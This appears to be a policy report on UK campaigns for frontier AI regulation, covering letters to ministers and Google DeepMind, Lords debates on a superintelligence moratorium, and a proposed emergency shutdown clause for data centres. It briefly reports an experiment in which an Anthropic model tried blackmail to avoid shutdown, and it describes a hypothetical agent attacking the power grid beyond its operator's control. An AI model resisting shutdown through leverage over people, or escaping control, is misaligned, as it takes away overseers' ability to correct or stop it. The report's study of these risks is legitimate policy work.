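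On 7 August 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California lawmakers in support of a frontier AI bill that Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February. They called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" (Pillay and Booth, 2024). The bill was in its last stages, so lawmakers could act on the letter within weeks. They passed the bill, and the governor then vetoed it. Hinton and Bengio are as influential in London as in Sacramento, but the UK had no government bill for them to support.

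More than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology executives issued a broad statement on 13 July 2026, a week before Burnham took office, warning that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. According to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), they addressed governments and businesses in general, so no particular government has to answer the statement.

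### Letters asking for other AI laws

Civil society groups wrote to British ministers, mostly about how public bodies and companies use AI on people. Before the 2024 election, more than 30 organisations, academics and unions asked Michelle Donelan, then the Conservative technology secretary, for a legal duty on the government to disclose when it uses AI to make decisions about people's lives. They wanted the duty added to a data bill then in the Lords, according to Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent*. The bill fell when Rishi Sunak called the election.

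The fullest such letter under Labour came from ten organisations and experts, including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the legal charity JUSTICE. They dated it 17 November 2026 and addressed it to Burnham, with a copy to Kanishka Narayan. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the text. The signatories want a "human rights-based AI Bill" with five elements:

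- duties on everyone involved in developing and using AI
- bans on AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights
- an independent regulator with enough power and money to enforce the rules
- ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI
- no exemptions that would weaken these protections

They also complain that the government missed the 14 November deadline for replying to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' September report.

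These groups had good reason not to ask for the promised frontier bill. Their examples are Black people losing access to housing and welfare, and officials using AI to make decisions about people seeking refuge. A law on a handful of frontier developers would do little about either, because a crude scoring system can do this kind of harm without any frontier company being involved. Duties on everyone who develops AI would also cover Google and OpenAI, but the signatories don't mention testing models for dangerous capabilities, the main concern of most campaigners for a frontier law.

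The ten signatories remind Burnham that he promised at Labour's conference to be "clear-eyed" about the risks of AI, but they don't mention the manifesto. Open Rights Group does mention it in a petition from the same campaign, *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), claiming that Labour "promised it would regulate AI" and that Keir Starmer gave in to pressure from technology companies. This overstates the promise, which covered only the companies building the most powerful models. The petition calls for bans on uses such as predicting crime and making decisions about asylum or welfare. At one count, 114 people had signed it.

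The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, also argued for wide rules. Its director, Gaia Marcus, helped launch a one-page paper calling for AI legislation across the whole economy. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) reports her warning that a wait-and-see policy ends up as whack-a-mole.

In October 2026 newspaper bosses, including those of The Guardian and The Sun, asked Burnham to support a much narrower measure, a private member's bill by the Conservative MP Damian Hinds that would make bots identify themselves when they copy material from British websites. According to Press Gazette's *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, they complained that the AI debate "fixates on distant, existential risks" while this harm was already happening. They were fairly open about competing with ControlAI for the prime minister's attention.

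| Date | Organiser | Addressed to | Signatories | Demand | Mentions the manifesto promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | Public Law Project and others | Michelle Donelan | Over 30 groups, academics and unions | Disclosure of government AI use | No, it came earlier |
| August 2025 | PauseAI UK | Demis Hassabis | 63 parliamentarians, 4 civil society groups | Prompt, full safety reports | No |
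| September 2026 | Open Rights Group (petition) | Andy Burnham | 114 members of the public at one count | Bans on AI uses that threaten rights | Yes, but as a promise on AI generally |
| October 2026 | National newspapers | Andy Burnham | Bosses of eight newspapers, plus others | Disclosure of who runs web bots | Not in the published extracts |
| November 2026 | Open Rights Group and others | Andy Burnham | Ten organisations and experts | Human rights-based AI bill | No |

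### PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. On 29 August 2025, its British branch published a letter to Demis Hassabis accusing his company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Google and other developers made around the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that ministers published the commitments on 21 May 2024, although press reports date the summit to February that year.

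In the first paragraph of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the eighth, they promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involved nobody could meet this commitment by saying so. A separate paragraph on transparency lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. A copy of the commitments is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

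Google released the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version that anyone could use for free, and published nothing about its safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run the tests and would publish a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model, when the product was ready. TIME points out that Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

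Fortune also asked Google in April whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a spokesperson didn't answer the question (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card that didn't mention outside testers. On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version that mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

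PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, argues that Google broke the spirit of the first paragraph by publishing its safety report so late, and explicitly broke the eighth by refusing to say whether governments had taken part in testing. I think that distinction is about right. The pledges set no deadline for a safety report, so lateness alone is hard to call a violation, but Google left a direct question about government testing unanswered for months.

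PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) demands that Google accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models, and name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with dates.

Google DeepMind replied through the press, where a spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The company also told TIME which outside testers it had used, among them Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This disclosure met most of the third demand, but only for this one model. Neither TIME nor Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, quotes the company giving a timetable or a new definition of deployment.

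The reply also revealed that Google had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it to the public, which the signatories hadn't alleged. This probably didn't break the commitments, since the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the choice of outside evaluations to the company. But AISI, whose main job is testing models before release, couldn't start until the public already had access.

### What a legislator's signature adds

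Press reports said 60 parliamentarians signed the letter, but PauseAI UK's page names 63, probably because a few signed late. Fourteen were MPs, 22 sat in the Lords (two of them bishops) and 27 belonged to the devolved legislatures. Eight of the MPs were from the Greens or Plaid Cymru and only three were from Labour. At least 13 of the 63 have also signed ControlAI's campaign statement, including Lord Browne and Baroness Kidron. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for support. The group also planned a protest over the same release for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* on its website.

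None of the signatories knew first-hand whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Hinton, Bengio and Russell could give an informed opinion on that kind of question and on whether a proposed test would catch the danger. A letter from experts is therefore most useful when lawmakers already have a draft law and want to know whether it is sound. It is less useful for getting a minister to introduce a bill, because that decision depends on parliamentary time, relations with Washington and other matters on which computer scientists have no special authority.

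Legislators can follow up a letter with questions, amendments and votes. They also attract more press coverage. A complaint about a late PDF would have interested mainly specialists if a former defence secretary had not signed it. The letter and renewed questions from TIME's reporters got Google to answer a question it had avoided in April.

PauseAI's signatories targeted a company, over which MPs have no more formal authority than anyone else unless Parliament passes a law. Three Commons committee chairs chose a better target on 10 June 2025, when they wrote to the technology secretary about a parliamentary working group on AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Joint letter from the Chairs of the Liaison Committee* (2025) lists this correspondence. By September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers had written to the prime minister in support of Sobel's bill, and the Labour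 MP Darren Jones had sent him a separate open letter about superintelligence.

### Broken commitments as an argument for binding regulation

PauseAI UK did not ask for a law in its letter, but its background paper gives two reasons for holding Google to account: keeping the international summits credible and helping future AI regulation to pass. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". TIME also mentioned Kyle's plan from before the election, and reports from February 2025 that ministers had delayed the law to stay closer to the Trump administration.

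The argument is that companies' promises can't substitute for the law. The government chose to rely on those promises while it delayed the law, but one company failed to keep them and no official could make it. The newspaper bosses reasoned the same way in 2026 about robots.txt, a file that websites use to tell bots which pages to leave alone. "Voluntary standards have failed," they wrote, because bots ignore the file on a massive scale.

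More than a month after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported in a longer model card that it had tested the model and concluded that it was significantly better at tasks such as hacking but not yet dangerous. That may well be correct, and one reply to the criticism is that no harm resulted, but people outside the company could check the conclusion only against Google's own account.

Another reply is that PauseAI picked on one of the better companies. When the letter came out, Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Nolan adds that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Miller said PauseAI chose Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. The objection has some force as a complaint about fairness to Google,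 but it helps the case for a law, because if several companies fall short in different ways, the problem is probably the voluntary arrangement rather than one company's carelessness.

I find it hardest to dismiss the objection that the commitments were badly drafted and the companies could fix them without Parliament. The letter's three demands are mostly requests for better voluntary commitments, with a clear definition of deployment and firm dates. A minister who wanted to avoid legislating could have taken up all three and asked every developer to agree. Google didn't accept the first two in its replies, which suggests that tighter wording would have been hard to get. Even with perfect wording, a company could change its mind, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release.

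A law would also need careful drafting. Under the plan Kyle described in opposition, Google would have had to share its test results, but perhaps only with officials, so the public might have learned no more than it did. The law would have to cover "experimental" releases, and it couldn't let OpenAI decide whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. The advantage of a law is that Parliament can give a regulator the power to settle such disputes and punish companies that ignore its decisions.

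On 28 November 2026 Burnham spoke to Hassabis and to Anthropic's Dario Amodei about the pace of AI development. Two days later he proposed four international guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Two of them were that developers should be open about the risks they know of and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Google had made voluntary promises on both in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

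## Debates and questions in Parliament on superintelligence

In early 2026, peers questioned ministers about superintelligence four times in under four weeks. The transcripts are on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard.

| Date in 2026 | Opened by | Subject | Did the opener thank ControlAI? | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Fairfax of Cameron (Conservative) | Short debate on keeping advanced AI safe and controllable | Yes | Lord Leong |
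| 26 January | Lord Hunt of Kings Heath (Labour) | Oral question on regulating the development of superintelligence | No | Baroness Lloyd of Effra |
| 29 January | Lord Hunt | Short debate on an international moratorium | Yes | Baroness Lloyd |
| 3 February | Baroness Berger (Labour) | Oral question on when superintelligence will arrive and what it will do to the UK | No | Lord Leong |

Fairfax said he was particularly grateful for ControlAI's support in preparing his speech. He called it "a company working in this area", which is legally correct but omits that it campaigns for the prohibition he went on to request. Hunt thanked the group on 29 January for "the support it is giving me", and Baroness Foster also thanked it in his debate. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, said ControlAI's advisers had told her that no technical solution to the control of superintelligence was in sight.

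In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza lists the two debates among ControlAI's main achievements and writes that the group "spearheaded" them. The speeches give that claim some support. Lord Goldsmith and Lord Clement-Jones both quoted a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Foster and Clement-Jones both said, much as ControlAI's briefers do, that developers grow AI rather than build it. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher and paediatrician, said in the first debate that she could discard some of her quotes because other speakers had already used them. But peers could also have found such material elsewhere, including in a House of Lords Library briefing.

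### What the speakers wanted

Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in the UK, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Neither he nor Hunt asked for the promised frontier bill, which ControlAI calls for in its campaign statement.

| Main request | Speakers |
|---|---|
| The law Labour promised | Lord Colgrain (Conservative), Baroness Foster (non-affiliated), Baroness Cass (Crossbench), Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) |
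| Other UK rules, powers or a commission, without mentioning the promise | Baroness Ritchie, Baroness Berger and Lord Stevenson (Labour), Baroness Kidron, Lord Tarassenko and Lord Patel (Crossbench), Baroness Neville-Jones and Baroness Harding (Conservative) |
| International action | Lord Hunt (Labour), Lord Strasburger (Liberal Democrat), the Bishop of Hereford, Viscount Camrose (Conservative) |
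| Prohibition, in the UK or worldwide | Lord Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith (Conservative) |

None of the four peers who reminded ministers of the promise belongs to Labour. Ritchie asked about a "legislative framework" and Berger asked when regulation would come, but neither mentioned the manifesto. Colgrain, who was mostly concerned about business, complained that companies had to prepare for heavy rules that might never arrive, but this doesn't necessarily mean he wanted the rules. Foster cited the manifesto on 8 January, but three weeks later she asked only for international efforts to prohibit superintelligence and for formal recognition of the extinction risk. Clement-Jones was the most persistent. On 26 January he asked Lloyd how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when it hadn't even published a consultation.

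Two speakers made it sound as if ControlAI's signatories had agreed to more than they had. Goldsmith said that numerous parliamentarians, including many in the room, had called for a prohibition until people know how to control superintelligence. Some had, but the campaign statement doesn't mention a prohibition. In the second debate, Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign. He then listed the group's proposals, starting with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, so a minister could easily have concluded that all those parliamentarians wanted the ban.

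### The case for a moratorium

Speakers had about four minutes each on 29 January, and nobody set out the whole argument for a moratorium in one speech. Put together from the debates, it runs like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control.
3. Losing control of it could be catastrophic and permanent.
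4. The companies won't stop on their own, because each expects its rivals to carry on.
5. Rules on how people use AI would come too late, so governments have to restrict its development.
6. Countries can agree on such a restriction, and the UK is well placed to start the talks.

Peers disagreed about how soon superintelligence might arrive. Fairfax thought it could come as early as 2030 and that governments had perhaps five years to act, while Cass feared they had less. Clement-Jones said many experts expected it within five to ten years. On 3 February, Lord Ranger, a Conservative who co-founded an AI business group, said most experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in every area) between 2040 and 2045, if at all. The argument for a treaty holds even if the dates are somewhat uncertain, because it only requires superintelligence to be a real possibility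 within the time it takes to negotiate one.

Speakers relied mainly on the companies' own words to support the claim that nobody can control a superintelligent system. Ritchie quoted OpenAI's statement that no one should deploy superintelligence without being able to "robustly align and control" it, and that this requires more technical work. Several peers also mentioned an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. The Bishop of Hereford wrongly described the systems that behaved this way as early examples of "super AI"; Anthropic had put an ordinary commercial model in a staged scenario. The experiment shows that a model can pursue a goal its developers didn't want, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone could control a far more capable one.

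As evidence that the outcome could be catastrophic, Hunt cited the government's own testers at AISI, who wrote in December 2025 that unintended behaviour could, in a worst case, lead to "irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Fairfax said Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. He seems to have meant a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 48% of respondents gave that answer and the median estimate was 5%. His argument that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry doesn't depend on the exact number. Engineers in those industries can base their estimates on decades of accident records, while the figures for superintelligence are educated guesses, so the real risk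 could be much lower or much higher.

Hunt described companies that had made superintelligence their explicit goal and felt compelled to move faster because their competitors were doing so. He and Foster both pointed to Demis Hassabis, who had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Hunt urged peers to take Hassabis at his word. The offer fits Hunt's claim that the companies need someone outside to stop them all at once, though such an offer is easy to make when nobody expects the condition to be met.

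The fifth step conflicts with government policy, which is to regulate most AI "at the point of use" through existing regulators such as Ofcom and the medicines regulator. Clement-Jones argued that this cannot work for superintelligence, because once a system surpasses human intelligence in every field, people will no longer be able to control it. He had made a simpler version of the point on 8 January, when he interrupted Leong to ask whether regulating users gave a "free pass" to general AI developers. That simpler point also applies to today's frontier models and is the basic reason for the promised frontier bill.

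Hunt argued that countries can cooperate even when relations are bad, citing the nuclear treaty that the Cold War powers agreed in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and claimed that every country signed it within two years. The treaty took effect within two years, but the last countries ratified it only in 2009. The nuclear treaty Hunt probably meant, on intermediate-range missiles, ended after the United States withdrew in 2019, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention. Hunt conceded that such agreements aren't perfect but argued that they have still made the world safer.

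### The Warnock committee

The comparison peers made most often was with the committee on the ethics of human fertilisation and embryology, which the UK government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead in 1982. The committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep one alive for only a couple of days. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, told the first debate that the rule had settled public opinion and lasted 40 years. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to do the same for AI, because AISI examines what models do but not what they should do. She raised the idea with Lloyd again on 26 January. Hunt included it in his argument three days later, saying that Warnock's framework had given the UK a competitive advantage in embryology and that leading on superintelligence could do the same.

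Harding had proposed a commission, not a moratorium. On 29 January, Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, supported her proposal because he thought a moratorium would fail. Clement-Jones said a Lords committee on AI had recommended a Warnock-style approach eight years earlier, but that governments had not followed it.

Hunt slightly oversimplified the history. He said the committee had done its work long before science made the practice possible, but the first IVF baby was born in 1978, four years before Warnock began. Her committee did act before long-term culture of embryos was possible. In that respect the case resembles superintelligence, and it supports the view that a country can set a limit before anyone can cross it.

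The comparison is weaker in other respects. Nobody can measure how close an AI system is to superintelligence as clearly as a laboratory can count 14 days. The embryo rule could also work without other countries' agreement, because no other country could endanger Britain by keeping an embryo alive for longer. Parliament didn't put the limit into law until 1990, eight years after the committee began. If Fairfax is right that only about five years are left, a second Warnock committee on the same timetable would lead to a law too late.

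### Objections in the chamber

By a rough count, the ten backbench and opposition speakers on 29 January split evenly on a moratorium. Hunt, Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford, Foster and Clement-Jones supported one. Neville-Jones, Tarassenko, Stevenson, Patel and Lord Markham, who spoke for the Conservatives, opposed one or doubted that it would work, as Parallel Parliament's transcript shows. Patel said that he lined up with Hunt on moratoriums, but a minute or two later said that they would not work.

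Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term. While Donald Trump was in the White House, she said, the US would not regulate the development of AI and would probably stand in the way of others who tried. Clement-Jones acknowledged that the US had rejected moratoriums and that the UK had declined to sign the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration, which sixty countries backed. Strasburger answered that an agreement would be hard to reach and harder to enforce, but that there was no choice. That explains why governments should try, but it doesn't make a reluctant president more likely to agree. Hunt argued more convincingly that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems or infrastructure, so Washington might change its mind if it came to believe in the danger.

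Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, said a moratorium would be unenforceable. Markham thought so too. He said North Korea had built a nuclear weapon even though doing so takes enriched uranium, massive infrastructure and the resources of a state, and other countries can detect the work. He thought superintelligence would take far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so a rogue state or even al-Qaeda might develop it first.

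Goldsmith had given the best reply to Markham's worry three weeks before Markham spoke. The most advanced AI depends on cutting-edge chips, which manufacturers make with a small supply of specialised machines and developers install in enormous data centres. Goldsmith saw these as choke points where governments could monitor and control development. He asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, an idea similar to the last-resort powers that Alex Sobel proposed ten weeks later. While the strongest models need that much hardware, a secret national programme is a more plausible threat than al-Qaeda. If developers find methods that need far less hardware, Markham's worry becomes serious.

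Markham also objected to a "one-sided" moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. His objection applies better to Fairfax, who wanted the UK to stop development on its own soil whatever other countries did. Markham objects because he sees a winner-takes-all race, in which it matters a great deal who develops superintelligence first. Hunt and Strasburger think the builder may not be able to control it, in which case North Korea would gain nothing by finishing first. Markham accepted that AI might pursue objectives different from ours, but he didn't explain how the winner would control it.

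Several speakers were concerned that the terms were vague. On 8 January Camrose, the former AI minister, asked for an internationally accepted definition of AGI, saying that without one, regulation would always lag behind capability. Tarassenko suggested a scale from a Google DeepMind paper that ranks AI at five levels, from matching an unskilled human at level 1 to outperforming every human at level 5. The scale also separates narrow AI, built for one task, from general AI. By this measure DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman at that task, and a careless ban would prohibit it.

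Tarassenko said that general AI was still at level 1, but the paper dates from 2023 and gave that rating to the chatbots of the time. He expected the next generation of frontier models to reach level 2. Even with a good definition based on performance, regulators can usually measure what a system can do only after someone has built it. A moratorium would therefore need to rely on something they can check earlier, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

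Lord Patel argued that a moratorium might delay AI's benefits. AI had worked out how proteins fold, he said, and researchers now had to learn quickly how proteins cause or prevent disease, which they couldn't do unless the technology developed faster. He said the same of new energy sources and the climate. But protein folding is an achievement of narrow AI, which the peers who wanted a moratorium didn't want to restrict, so his best example doesn't count against their proposal. Delaying benefits that only general systems could bring is a fairer objection, but nobody in the debate tried to estimate what would be lost. Stevenson objected on principle, saying that inquiry and discovery are deeply ingrained in people and that governments shouldn't suppress the AI revolution.

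The sceptics' own proposals were closer to the promised frontier bill than any of Hunt's requests. Tarassenko wanted a consultation on regulating general AI, including whether to put AISI on a statutory footing and compel companies to open their models for testing. Neville-Jones said researchers should have to tell the government what they are working on, and companies should report how they use AI and be audited. Patel suggested working with countries that had begun to regulate, such as South Korea. Stevenson doubted that Ofcom could take on superintelligence when it was struggling with its existing duties, and wanted a new regulatory structure. Ministers' objection that a moratorium was unrealistic did not answer these more modest requests.

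### What Leong and Lloyd answered

The AI minister Kanishka Narayan stated the government's policy before the debates, in a written answer of 3 December 2025. He said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility must be taken seriously (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

Leong's reply to Fairfax stayed close to that position. He said that some experts thought AGI could arrive by 2030 and that nobody could be sure how AI would develop. He said AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and that its alignment project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under control, would distribute up to £15 million. He also said most AI should be regulated at the point of use. He did not agree to any of Fairfax's three requests, and described the MI5 warning that had prompted the debate as a matter of responsibility and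 not of "panic or science fiction scenarios".

He was less guarded when Clement-Jones and Kidron pressed him. He told Clement-Jones that ministers were trying to find out what was best, and at which level to regulate, before they came up with a solution. He told Kidron that he personally thought it would be very difficult to have one AI bill "to cover everything", but Labour had never promised such a bill.

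On 26 January Lloyd, a technology minister, was more sceptical than Narayan had been. She said people were still debating the definition of superintelligence and whether it was achievable. When Clement-Jones asked about the missing consultation, she replied that she would keep peers updated "should and when we bring forward a consultation ahead of any potential legislation", according to Parallel Parliament. Peter Kyle had promised to launch that consultation shortly, but Lloyd wouldn't commit to holding one. She answered Harding's request for a commission by describing AISI's research, though Harding had complained that AISI's work is scientific and doesn't settle what AI should be allowed to do.

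On 29 January, Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium. Lloyd did not use the word "moratorium" in her reply. She said the government was prepared to take further action but that she could not speculate on legislation. She listed some of the UK's international work, such as coordinating a network of ten countries on the science of testing AI and helping to shape the Council of Europe's convention. She gave Tarassenko no date for a consultation and did not respond to Foster's request to recognise extinction as a national security priority. Near the end she said that being a global leader in developing and deploying AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all", whereas Hunt had argued throughout his speech that the race to lead was the source of the danger.

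The nearest thing to a new statement came on 3 February, when Leong said, in answer to a question from Berger, that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. He said this would significantly affect the economy and national security. In January he had given the same date for AGI, a lower threshold. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected in the next couple of years. He hadn't said this, but he didn't correct her. She then asked for independent testing before and after release and for a date for regulation, arguing that leading companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges. Leong said the government would "legislate where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation, and gave no date.

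His other answers that day were less precise (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify the Council of Europe's convention, and Leong replied by listing international bodies that the UK works with. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, asked whether the government might copy a Californian requirement for developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model. Leong said "we must do more" and went on to skills training and support for small firms. He also said, probably by mistake, that AISI had carried out more than 30 tests in the last couple of months. In January he had given that figure as the total number of models tested so far.

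Neither minister committed the government to anything beyond its stated policy. Leong's doubt about a single bill was a personal view and pointed away from legislation, and his remark about 2030 reported other people's opinions. Narayan's next written answer on the subject, on 5 March, repeated Leong's January phrase about a "long-term, science-led approach" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The tone changed much later, under Burnham, who read MPs a warning from AISI that AI might outrun human control (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*). Days afterwards, Narayan said he was "incredibly worried" about extinction (LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*).

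### The Commons and Westminster Hall

MPs had debated AI safety before the peers did. On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened a debate on it in Westminster Hall (Parallel Parliament (2025)). He thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI, a different campaign group, for helping him prepare and encouraged all MPs to read the group's briefing, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*.

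lgonza reports that by early May 2026 the Backbench Business Committee had approved another Westminster Hall debate, on the risks from advanced AI systems. It is unclear whether or when that debate took place. The most likely match is the 8 July debate on government policy on AI and its impact on society, which Neil Duncan-Jordan, the Labour MP for Poole, opened. However, its subject was broader, and nothing in the record links it to the committee's decision.

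If this was the approved debate, its main subject had changed from superintelligence to jobs. Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* (2026) records that Duncan-Jordan mentioned the foreign secretary's recent comparison of the threat from AI to Hiroshima, then spent most of his opening speech on work, tax and ownership. He called for a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI, a right for workers to negotiate over its introduction, and a wider digital services tax. Sir John Hayes, a Conservative, recalled that Parliament had taken 25 years to accept that it must regulate the internet. Anneliese Dodds, who has signed ControlAI's campaign statement, mainly wanted the UK to have more control over the AI it depends on, including access to frontier models.

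In the main chamber, MPs got the same answer as the peers. Asked about responsible development on 20 May, Narayan listed AISI, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). None of these would bind the companies that build the models. An MP followed up by citing scientists' warnings of existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats.

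## The proposed power to shut down data centres and AI models in an emergency

In early 2026 campaigners who wanted enforceable rules on AI had no frontier bill to amend, so they turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 18 March Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12, which would let a minister order data centres or AI models shut down in an emergency, as a last resort. Sobel and the press call this a kill switch. ControlAI worked with him on the clause, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

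The cyber bill was attractive partly because, as a government bill, it was sure of time in Parliament. Ministers carried it over into the new session in May 2026. It already covered data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run, with Ofcom as their regulator. It also let ministers write further rules by regulation, so Sobel could attach a new power to an existing one.

The UK Government's *Summary of the Bill* presents the bill as a defence against cyber-attacks, so Sobel had to write about AI as a cause of failures in computer networks. Most of the gaps in his clause come from this restriction.

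### What new clause 12 would have allowed

The clause said only that regulations "may" give the secretary of state this power, so a government that disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and never written the regulations.

According to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, an "AI security or operational emergency" exists when the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that:

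1. something has compromised the security or operation of at least one of the networks the bill protects;
2. an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused this or contributed to it, whether or not the AI acted autonomously; and
3. the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The second condition covers both a criminal gang using AI as a tool and a model acting by itself. But the AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to the operators of essential services.

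In such an emergency the minister could order the shutdown of either the AI system or the whole data centre. Within seven days the minister would have to give Parliament a report explaining why, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would vote on whether the shutdown should continue.

The regulations would require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Breaking these rules would be a crime, and if the minister suspected an offence, officials could close the premises or turn systems off themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the action or order compensation. The clause gives operators no similar right to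 challenge the original shutdown order, so they would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a minister's decision in court.

Eleven MPs sponsored the clause with Sobel:

| Party | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| Labour (8) | Alex Sobel, Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett, John Whitby |
| Conservative (2) | George Freeman, Sir Desmond Swayne |
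| Plaid Cymru (1) | Ben Lake |
| Independent (1) | Iqbal Mohamed |

Freeman is a former science minister. No Liberal Democrat MP is on the list, although a Liberal Democrat peer took up the idea six months later.

The clause mentions superintelligence only near the end, where it would require ministers to report every six months on what might cause such an emergency. They would have to consider AI that could escape human control, endanger national security by itself and upset relations between countries, including systems that people call superintelligent. ControlAI calls this a definition of superintelligence and says it could be the first in any law. That is generous, because the text treats superintelligent AI as one example within a wider group and only requires ministers to report on it.

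### The same model in Britain and abroad

Suppose the regulations are in force and a company runs an AI agent for thousands of British customers from a data centre near London. The agent breaks into the control systems of the electricity network and the company can't stop it. The minister has reasonable grounds to believe that all three conditions apply, and uses the secure line to order the data centre's operator to shut the agent down. Staff have rehearsed this, so they do it quickly. If they can't separate the agent from everything else in the building, the minister can order the operator to shut down the whole site. This stops the attack unless the agent is also running somewhere else.

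Suppose the company instead runs the same agent for the same customers from Virginia. The damage in Britain is the same, but the minister can't order a shutdown under the clause, because it covers only data centres in the UK. The minister can ask the company to act, or ask the US government to compel it. TechRadar reports similar efforts to create a shutdown power in the US, which would help if they succeeded and American officials agreed that the emergency was serious.

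In this second case, a power the government had already put in the bill is more useful. As Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* (2026) explains, the secretary of state would be able to direct organisations to act in incidents that may affect national security. A minister could probably use this power to make the electricity company cut its connections to the outside world.

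Other cases fall between these two:

| Where the model is running | Could the minister shut it down under clause 12? |
|---|---|
| UK data centre, open to the public, attacking a British network | Yes |
| UK data centre, open to the public, no attack yet | Probably not, since nothing has compromised a network |
| UK data centre, unreleased and still in testing | Probably not, since it isn't available to the public or to essential services |
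| Data centre abroad | No |
| Copies in many countries | Only the copies in UK data centres that the bill covers |

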